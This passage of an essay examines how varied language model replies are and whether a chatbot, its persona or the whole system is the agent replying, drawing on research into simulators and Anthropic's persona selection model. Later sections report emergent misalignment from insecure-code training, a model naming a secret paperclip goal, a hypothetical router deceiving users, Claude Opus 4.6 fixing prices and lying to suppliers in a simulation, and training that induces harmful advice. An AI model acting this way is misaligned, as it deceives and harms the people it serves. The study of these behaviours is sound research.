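Length is a possible alternative explanation, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues therefore also measured how many four-character strings two answers shared in their first 500 characters. Two answers from the same model still overlapped about twice as much as answers from two people. This check is imperfect because the first 500 characters usually cover a whole human answer but only the opening of a model's, and openings may be especially formulaic.

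Their results also show that incoherent answers can count as diverse. Only eight of the 253 pairs of models gave less similar answers than people did, and all eight included one of two tiny models that often become incoherent outside English. Different models' answers were also less alike than people's in Basque, one of the languages the models were worst at translating into. Across the study, models gave more varied answers in languages they handled badly.

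*NoveltyBench* deals with this by also scoring quality. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues trained a classifier to judge, by their rule, whether a reader would benefit from both replies in a pair, and it agreed with human judgments on 79 per cent of test pairs. They then drew ten replies per prompt from each of 20 models, using 1,100 prompts such as requests for a riddle or for the best car to buy. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different replies out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.9, and a Llama model with only a billion parameters gave 6.7. Larger models often gave fewer different replies than smaller ones in the same family. All of these models are now old, so only the general pattern is likely to be useful.

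Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also wrote eight answers themselves for 100 of the prompts, and these were more varied than most of the models' answers. They all worked or studied at one institution, so they regard this variation as roughly a lower bound on how much people vary.

Their combined score gives a repeated reply no credit and counts each further reply 0.8 times as much as the one before. If *u*ᵢ is the quality of reply *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, the score for ten replies is

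(0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰)) Σ 0.8^(*i* − 1) *u*ᵢ, summed over the replies that are new

A model that gives the same quality-8 reply ten times scores only 1.8. The small Llama model scored 2.8 despite its variety, because many of its replies were poor. The score suits someone who is brainstorming and keeps asking for more replies. The friend gets only one message, so a model that reliably produces an 8 would be a good choice for her.

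Other research supports this. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

### One word from 105 models

One-word answers avoid most of the problems with embeddings and classifiers, because two answers either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) began with 44 models in July 2026 and covered 105 by October. It gave each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and asked for a one-word reply.

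"Oak" made up 95 per cent of answers about trees, "hammer" 95 per cent of those about tools and "rose" 92 per cent of those about flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Oak was just as dominant when Parikh let the models answer at any length, so the one-word limit doesn't explain this. The models don't simply choose the most common English word either, since only 14 categories had a favourite that was more common in English than the other answers given.

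Models that avoid the favourite tend to agree on a second choice. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91 per cent were "mustard". When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers. He concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. The evidence supports this well for one-word answers. Models can differ in more ways in longer replies, although the river metaphor suggests that they don't always do so.

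For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those of American students who had listed examples in an earlier study, counting only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers, against 36 per cent for the students.

These figures pool eight answers per model, while each person gave one. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories for which he had the full range of human answers. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. He points out that this isn't a matched experiment, since the students were listing as many examples as they could, in about 2004. The procedure alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, and a broader group of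 people would probably vary more than students do.

Ninety-two per cent of the models' answers matched an answer that at least one person gave in the earlier study, so the models' answers are nearly always plausible. But they cover only part of the human range. When asked for a fruit, 14 per cent of the students thought of an orange first, while only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". The models can certainly produce the word, so the narrowing is again in their default answers.

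### When variety is wanted

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation is good depends on the purpose of the task, and describes four kinds of purpose. For facts and reasoning, such as naming the capital of France, variation in the answer is error, although two programs can be written differently and both work. For safety, a model should refuse a dangerous request however the user words it. Creative work and open-ended conversation benefit from variety. Representing different groups does too, because a model that always describes the majority leaves everyone else out.

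One request can involve several of these purposes. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should give the same facts about drug interactions, and none should include a dangerous dose, but a good answer also covers a range of treatments.

The friend's message can be divided up similarly. If she asks whether she can appeal against the employer's decision, the answer shouldn't depend on a random draw. If she writes that she no longer sees the point of anything, every reply should take that seriously. Otherwise, sympathy, a question and a joke may all be acceptable. Dhingra adds that conversations should vary between users but stay consistent with each user's preferences, so a friend who has asked not to be given advice shouldn't get some the next day for variety.

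Dhingra acknowledges that the framework offers no way to decide between conflicting purposes. It still helps in interpreting the measurements, particularly through its distinction between variety across several replies and variety within one. Suppose a model answers every question about car-free streets by setting out the same three positions. Its replies would be very similar and would look collapsed on Jiang and colleagues' measure, yet every user would see the whole range of views.

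### Random variety and variety that follows people

When asked to name a country, 66 per cent of the students in Parikh's comparison said the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and otherwise spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. This is one of the two categories in which the models' answers were less concentrated than people's. But the students' answers reflected who they were (students in Peru would presumably have said Peru), while the models' answers depended only on which model was answering and on chance.

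We can separate these two sources of variety by calculating the effective number twice, once for all replies pooled and once for the replies to each friend. For the second figure, we average the entropies of the replies to each friend and then take the exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow a similar division from ecology, where researchers compare the diversity of single sites with that of a whole region.

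Suppose a model ignores all information about a friend and always draws its reply from the four human shares. The effective number is 3.1 both for the pooled replies and for the replies to any one friend, so the ratio of the first to the second is 1. A second model always sends each friend the kind of reply that suits her. Sympathy suits 50 per cent of the friends, a question 30 per cent, advice 15 per cent and a joke 5 per cent. Its pooled replies also have an effective number of 3.1, but each friend gets only one kind, so the ratio is 3.1. Raising the first model's temperature to 2 would increase its pooled figure to 3.7 and make it look more diverse than the second, but its ratio would still be 1, and it would send more jokes to friends they don't suit.

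Jiang, Parikh, Davey, Zhang and their colleagues all sent models the same prompt repeatedly, with no information about who was asking. Their results are good evidence that models' default replies are narrow, but can't show whether the replies would vary in the right way if the models had more information about the person. Pew Research Center's digital twins come closer to testing this, because each prompt described a different panellist. The answers followed the descriptions too closely, and members of the same group appeared more alike than they really are.

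A higher ratio is therefore not always better. People who know the same things about a friend still send her different messages. To match them, a model would need to vary its messages about as much as people do, both for each friend and across all friends.

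## Agency: who or what is replying

Suppose a model varied its messages just as people do, both for each friend and across all friends. A sceptic could still deny that anyone had replied to the friend who lost out on the job:

1. A speaker gives one reply, and gives it for a reason.
2. A distribution over many people's replies is nobody's reply.
3. A language model produces a distribution of that kind, and a random draw picks the reply from it.
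4. So a model that samples its replies is not a speaker.

### An unpredictable friend and an actor

Bob can be unpredictable too. Someone who knows him well might see a 60 per cent chance that he sympathises, a 30 per cent chance that he asks what happened and a 10 per cent chance that he jokes. Those figures are a distribution of replies, but nobody would conclude from them that Bob isn't a speaker. His message would still be his even if chance events in his brain determined which one he wrote.

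The argument also confuses a distribution of replies with a single reply sampled from it. The friend receives one reply, which is usually coherent because each token depends on the ones before it. For example, a reply that starts "I'm so" seldom turns into a joke halfway through.

Bob's possible messages do differ from the hundred people's, in that they all come from someone with the same memories of the friend and the same wish to help her. Among the hundred people, the one who writes "Did you prepare at all?" and the one who offers to bring dinner want different things. If a model's replies are like draws from that crowd, no single set of aims explains them. This is a better argument for the sceptic than the one from randomness, because it depends on a lack of stable aims and would still work if nothing were random.

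Acting complicates the requirement that a speaker have a reason for what she says. When an actor playing Bob says "I'm so sorry" on stage, Bob's reason is that his friend is unhappy, while the actor's is that the line is in the script or, if she is improvising, that it suits the scene. So a line can express a character's reasons even when whoever produces it has different ones. But the actor is also a person who could offer sympathy of her own after the show. People disagree about whether there is anything comparable behind a chatbot's character.

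### Three candidates and two kinds of agency

When a chat assistant replies to the friend, at least three things could be doing the replying. The first is the network. The second is the persona, a character with traits and aims whose words the network produces, usually the Assistant. The third is the whole system, which also includes the sampling procedure, the developer's instructions, and any memory or other program the developer has connected.

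"Agency" is also ambiguous. In a weak sense, a system is an agent if supposing that it has goals predicts its behaviour better than any other description we have. A chess program is an agent in this sense, since someone who has never seen its code can predict that it will move a threatened queen. Marks and colleagues, who set out Anthropic's persona selection model, use a slightly stronger definition. For them, an agent is roughly something that prefers some outcomes to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to get the outcomes it prefers.

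In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) defend a much stronger sense, in which an agent has its own goals and sustains them by its own activity. They set three conditions. An agent must produce, or at least maintain, itself as something distinct from its surroundings. This effort must make some things good for it and others bad. And it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it, so that it is the source of its actions.

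A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and this makes sugar good for it and certain poisons bad. It moves accordingly. A hospital patient may benefit when a nurse turns him over in bed, but he hasn't acted, because the nurse moved him. Barandiaran and Almendros think habits can do for people what metabolism does for the bacterium. If being a good friend is part of who Bob is, writing to her helps him remain that person, and a careless message would be a failure by his own standards.

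On their account, ChatGPT fails the first condition because engineers keep it running and nothing it writes helps to maintain it. It fails the second because its developers chose the measure of error that training reduced. It is also hard, on this account, to say what the agent would be, since the input, the network's operations and the hardware are all poor candidates. ChatGPT gets partial credit as a source of action, because each token it produces goes back into its input and changes what comes next.

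As evidence that ChatGPT has no standards of its own, they say that it can find its mistakes when asked but never notices them otherwise. This is out of date. In an example from Marks and colleagues, someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It answered that this was incorrect, then wrote that it was correct after all and apologised for the confusion, though nobody had pointed out the mistake. The deeper reason for denying that ChatGPT has standards is that nothing is at stake for it, and that reason doesn't depend on whether it catches errors.

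Tools and memory change the system as a whole more than they change the network. Barandiaran and Almendros compare ChatGPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. Developers supply similar aids, including stored summaries, written plans, checks on earlier output, links to other programs, and other copies of the model. If a system kept notes about the friend and wrote to her on Thursday, without a prompt, to ask how she was, it would be far more the source of its message than a chat window is, but it still wouldn't meet the other two conditions.

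It isn't obvious that a speaker needs strong agency. A bacterium has it but can't comfort anyone, so strong agency isn't enough for conversation. A chatbot that had to earn the money for its own servers would come closer to maintaining itself, but its condolences would hardly be more sincere. Strong agency does, however, explain what it would mean for a reason to be the speaker's own, which weak agency does not.

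### Simulators

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a writer using the name janus published the essay "Simulators", which attributes agency to the characters in a model's text rather than to the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts that people worried about advanced AI had spent the previous decade comparing imaginary designs: agents that would pursue goals in the world, genies that would carry out commands, and oracles that would answer questions. Janus argues that GPT models are instead simulators, and calls the characters they produce "simulacra".

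The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. Everything in an exam room happens according to those laws, but when a student fails, nobody concludes that the laws don't know the material. Similarly, the network is the rule by which a text develops, while a character is something that develops under that rule. The same network can continue the speech of a villain or of the detective who catches him, and both characters disappear when the scene ends.

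The first stage of training teaches a network to predict text well, but this doesn't show that the network has the goal of predicting well. An agent with that goal should try to make its task easier, for example by writing very predictable text. The first stage gives a network no reason to do this, because the network only predicts text that somebody else wrote and training can't favour predictions for their later effects.

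Critics have found the word "simulator" misleading because it suggests that the network holds a copy of one situation and runs it forward. The sentence "I didn't get the job" could come from a text message, a novel or a careers forum, and the network's probabilities reflect all of these until later words rule some out. Janus's defenders say they always meant this, so the critics are objecting more to the name than to the view.

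A more substantial objection is that prediction can require abilities that no character has. Suppose a web page gives the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply, but a program that predicts the page from left to right has to find the factors, which is much harder. A perfect predictor would therefore be more capable than the people it imitates. We can't learn everything about the network by studying its characters, even though this extra ability doesn't give the network goals. Researchers also have to find out by experiment what a network has learned to do, because the training objective doesn't determine it.

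### Role play and twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop janus's idea for chatbots. They recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can keep using words like "believes" and "wants" about the character without applying them literally to the network. The role comes from the opening instructions and the conversation so far. This explains how users got threats and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Rejected lovers are common in fiction, so once a conversation began to read like a love triangle, a rejected lover's lines became likely continuations.

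A scripted actor knows the part in advance, whereas a chatbot is more like an improviser. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Suppose the chatbot's answers have ruled out everything but a spoon and a key when the user gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names the spoon. She regenerates the reply, and this time it names the key. Both objects fit all the earlier answers, and the chatbot hadn't settled on either. A person who had thought of the key at the start would name the key however often she asked.

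Shanahan and colleagues think the character itself is like the object. At any point in the conversation, many characters fit what the chatbot has written so far, and each new line narrows them down without ever leaving exactly one. They call this distribution over characters a superposition.

Different answers show that nothing had fixed the object. At a very low temperature, though, a model would name the same object every time even if it had settled on nothing before the final question. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the problem is easy to fix by having the chatbot write the object down in a note that the user doesn't see. Current assistants often write hidden reasoning before they reply, and if the system keeps that text until the end of the game, the commitment is as real as Bob's memory of the key. Twenty questions therefore tests the whole system, and the result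 can depend on whether that system keeps notes.

An assistant's reason for a reply, like the hidden object, may not be settled until someone asks about it. If the friend asks an assistant why it replied with a question, one sampled answer might be that she seemed to want to talk, and another that it didn't know enough to help. Either answer may be made up to fit the conversation. People misreport their reasons too, but Bob usually had some reason before she asked.

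Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense", and no beliefs or goals. In their view, a chatbot that turns nasty has no true self to reveal. But a character that only plays at revenge can still do real damage if the system can send emails, and at that point they find the difference between playing an agent and being one "a little moot". Their account is explicitly about base models, so it leaves open what post-training does.

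### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues describe a persona selection model, which they credit largely to earlier writers, including janus and Shanahan. In this model, a network learns to produce many personas during pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what users see. If this is right, the replies reflect one character's aims and are no longer like draws from a crowd.

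The persona selection model predicts that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the rewarded reply to the prompt. This would explain some strange results. Models trained to write insecure computer code later expressed a wish to harm people. Others, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The wish to do harm didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short public version, compares the difference between writing insecure code unasked and writing it on request to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

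Bayes' rule shows how such an inference could work. Suppose careless programmers are 300 times as common as malicious ones in the training text, but a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to put an unexplained security hole in a program. After one program with a hole, the author is still 30 times as likely to be careless as malicious. After two by the same author, the ratio is 3 to 1, and after three, malice is more than three times as likely as carelessness. The figures are invented, and training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows why a habit can be much stronger evidence about character than a single act.

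The evidence from behaviour is more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. These examples suggest that the network draws on human writing when it writes the Assistant's lines. They are weaker evidence of a single character, because a speaker that is an AI in one message and says it will wear a blazer in the next looks more like the shifting set of roles Shanahan describes.

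Evidence from inside the networks is more useful. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Training on harmful examples made this feature more active in the Assistant, and turning it up or down changed how badly the Assistant behaved. Another team found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and changing it also changes what the model writes. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to mark helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much carries over.

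The second team also found that emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's usual region. The friend's message may well start such a conversation, which could make the character less stable when she most needs it to be stable.

### Evidence that complicates the model

Assistants sometimes behave in ways no person would. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network's limits, much as a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author got it wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute to the network anything that doesn't fit the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues do say it would count against the theory if text in the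 Assistant's lines served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as carrying a coded message.

In their most interesting experiment, the prompt is a user's message that gives the Assistant one task if a coin lands heads, such as a simple probability problem, and another if it lands tails, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to finish the user's sentence rather than reply as the Assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the prompt, including ones that swapped heads and tails, it still favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas the base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50 per cent.

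So the Assistant's preferences affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues consider several views of where goals might be found in a system like this, and three of them explain the coin differently:

| View | Where the goals are | Why the coin favours the preferred task |
|---|---|---|
| "Shoggoth", after a tentacled monster in horror fiction | In the network, which wears the Assistant as a mask | The network has acquired preferences like the Assistant's |
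| Narrative | In the kind of story the network is telling | The network predicts stories that go the Assistant's way |
| Operating system | Only in the personas | The Assistant's traits leak into other text |

They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. If developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray a liar, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is honestly ignorant. In the second case, the system deceives the user although no character in it has lied, and someone who studied only the personas would miss the deception.

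Other observations are evidence against the network having strong goals of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and completed the file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might. A network with such goals would presumably pursue them outside the chat format too. Marks and colleagues leave the question open, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

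### Criticisms and tests since February 2026

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* questions whether a well-chosen persona could make a superintelligent AI safe, and it compares this list of views to free association. The complaint has some merit, since we learn little about whether the network has goals from a theory that is compatible with all of these views.

One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues made a sharper objection, that most of the evidence could have supported the model whichever way it came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if training on such code had not made models malicious, a defender could have said the model predicted that. One of the three replied that the security holes in the experiment looked deliberate, and that he had come to believe in personas partly because of this result. The commenter disagreed about how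 deliberate they looked, but admitted the bird names were harder to explain away.

The invented figures about programmers suggest that the reader is right about a single example, where carelessness is by far the most likely explanation, but less clearly right about thousands of examples. Someone who can choose the figures afterwards can get either answer, so the reader's request for surprising predictions made in advance is fair.

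Later studies have tested parts of the model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that programs trained to detect emotion in a network's internal activity did as well on base models as on the assistants made from them, and presents this as direct support for the model. The finding supports the claim that post-training builds on what is already in the base model, but it does not address whether the Assistant is the only source of goals.

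*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave the open model Gemma-3-27B fifteen persona descriptions and measured each persona's preferences among 500 tasks. For further tests, it selected six personas whose preferences differed measurably from the default Assistant's and were spread out from one another. These six show that one network can have quite different preferences depending on the persona it plays, so at least some preferences are the persona's. They don't show how much personas usually differ, because the paper selected them for their differences.

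*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults him. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. An Assistant trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users. The paper also trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on characters whose body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and gave good advice about them. This training made the model's Assistant less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

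The Assistant picked up more habits from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, it mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. When the researchers used a different system prompt to produce a dismissive persona, that persona picked up more from the dismissive characters.

*Story Imprinting* suggests that this may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain no AIs. That is a minor conflict, since Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to draw on human characters. The training format is a bigger problem, because in each example a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote one. A novelist can write about a poisoner without being one, and by the reasoning about the school play, a requested story about sabotage should show only that the Assistant can write stories. Yet the sabotage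 carried over to the Assistant's own behavior, so the Assistant seems less separate from its characters than the comparison with an author suggests.

### Reward training and long tasks

Janus argued from how prediction training works that the network has no goals, but reward training works differently. It rewards whole replies or whole tasks, so early steps can become more common because of what they lead to. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned this way to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to imitate, so any goal-directed behaviour they showed can't have come from a persona.

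Some developers think that post-training mostly brings out what the base model could already do. The strictest version of this view treats post-training as giving a simulator more information about who is speaking. The formula for reward training with a penalty shows when that could be true. At β = 1, its factor exp(β*r*) acts as the evidence in Bayes' rule. At β = 1,000, a common setting, the same evidence is counted a thousand times. A reply that was extremely rare in human writing can then become the usual one, and it may suit a character nobody has written about.

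Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied to suppliers and others in negotiations to cut its costs. This is weak agency, since the goal of profit predicts the behaviour well. The behaviour doesn't show whose agency it is. Ruthless business people are familiar characters, so the Assistant may have been playing one, but a network that had learned to do whatever raises a score could have behaved the same way.

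Their impression is that personas did not become worse predictors of behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year. They call this an intuition, and they expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for goals to develop outside any persona. Commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues, another reader expected reward training to distort the Assistant gradually instead of replacing it, until it made little sense to separate the Assistant from the network. The result would descend from a human character roughly as a bat's wing descends from a forelimb. What the character wants would then be a poor guide to the system's behaviour, though the system could still be an agent in the weak sense.

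When a system works alone for long periods, the whole system becomes a stronger candidate for the agent that is replying. A long task requires plans and records that last from one step to the next, and these serve the same purpose as the hidden note in twenty questions. A goal written in them can still guide the work after the conversation that produced it has ended.

### What a stable persona answers, and what it costs

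If the Assistant is stable, the sceptic's better argument fails. The replies all come from a single set of traits and aims, and drawing one at random is no worse than not knowing which message Bob will send. The reply also has a reason in the weak sense, because we can predict from the Assistant's aim of helping the friend what the system writes to her and how the reply would change if she wrote something else. The reason isn't the Assistant's own in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense, since nothing goes badly for the Assistant if the message hurts her. The persona also doesn't settle whether the reply is an assertion, or whether it comes from the kind of intention Grice described.

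The same Assistant may also be talking to a million other people, usually without any record of those conversations. Hamlet can likewise be on stage in ten cities at once, and we don't ask which one is real. But a friend who asks whether the Assistant that comforted her yesterday remembers her today is asking about something more particular than a character. Only the whole system, including its stored notes about her, could provide that continuity.

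Stability has a price in range. Suppose that half of the hundred people are warm and the other half practical:

| Kind of reply | Warm half | Practical half | All hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Question | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Advice | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Joke | 0% | 10% | 5% |

A model that always plays a warm person has a recognisable character, but it never advises or jokes, and its total variation distance from the hundred people is 0.30. If the model instead picks one of the two types afresh for every reply, it matches the hundred people exactly, but the friend may find that a different person answers each time she writes. The model could also pick a type at the start of each conversation and keep to it, which would match the hundred people across users and still give each user one steady partner. Developers have good reasons not to do this, because they want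 every user to get the same well-tested character, and few would want to give one user in twenty a tactless one.

A single Assistant can still play other people on request, as GPT-4.5 did in the Turing test. The coin experiment suggests that it does so imperfectly, because a model that favours certain outcomes as the Assistant may also favour them when it writes as somebody else. Its characters would then be more alike than their roles suggest, which would fit Naous, Laban and colleagues' finding that better assistants were worse at playing users.

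A stable character can also respond in different ways. Bob teases one friend and listens quietly to another. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tries to give models some of this flexibility. It uses "persona" for the approach a reply takes, and scores this separately from how well the reply is written. One test of whether a model challenges people without contempt compares 642 situations in which a judge model considered a challenge warranted with 605 in which it didn't. The training rewarded replies whose approach was close to that of a human reply, and the finished models had to choose an approach from the situation alone. The study reports that learning the approach and refining the delivery improved results on the two together. The language models that judge the replies agree with the majority of human raters on only 72 to 73 per cent of pairs, so they will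 sometimes reward the wrong approach.
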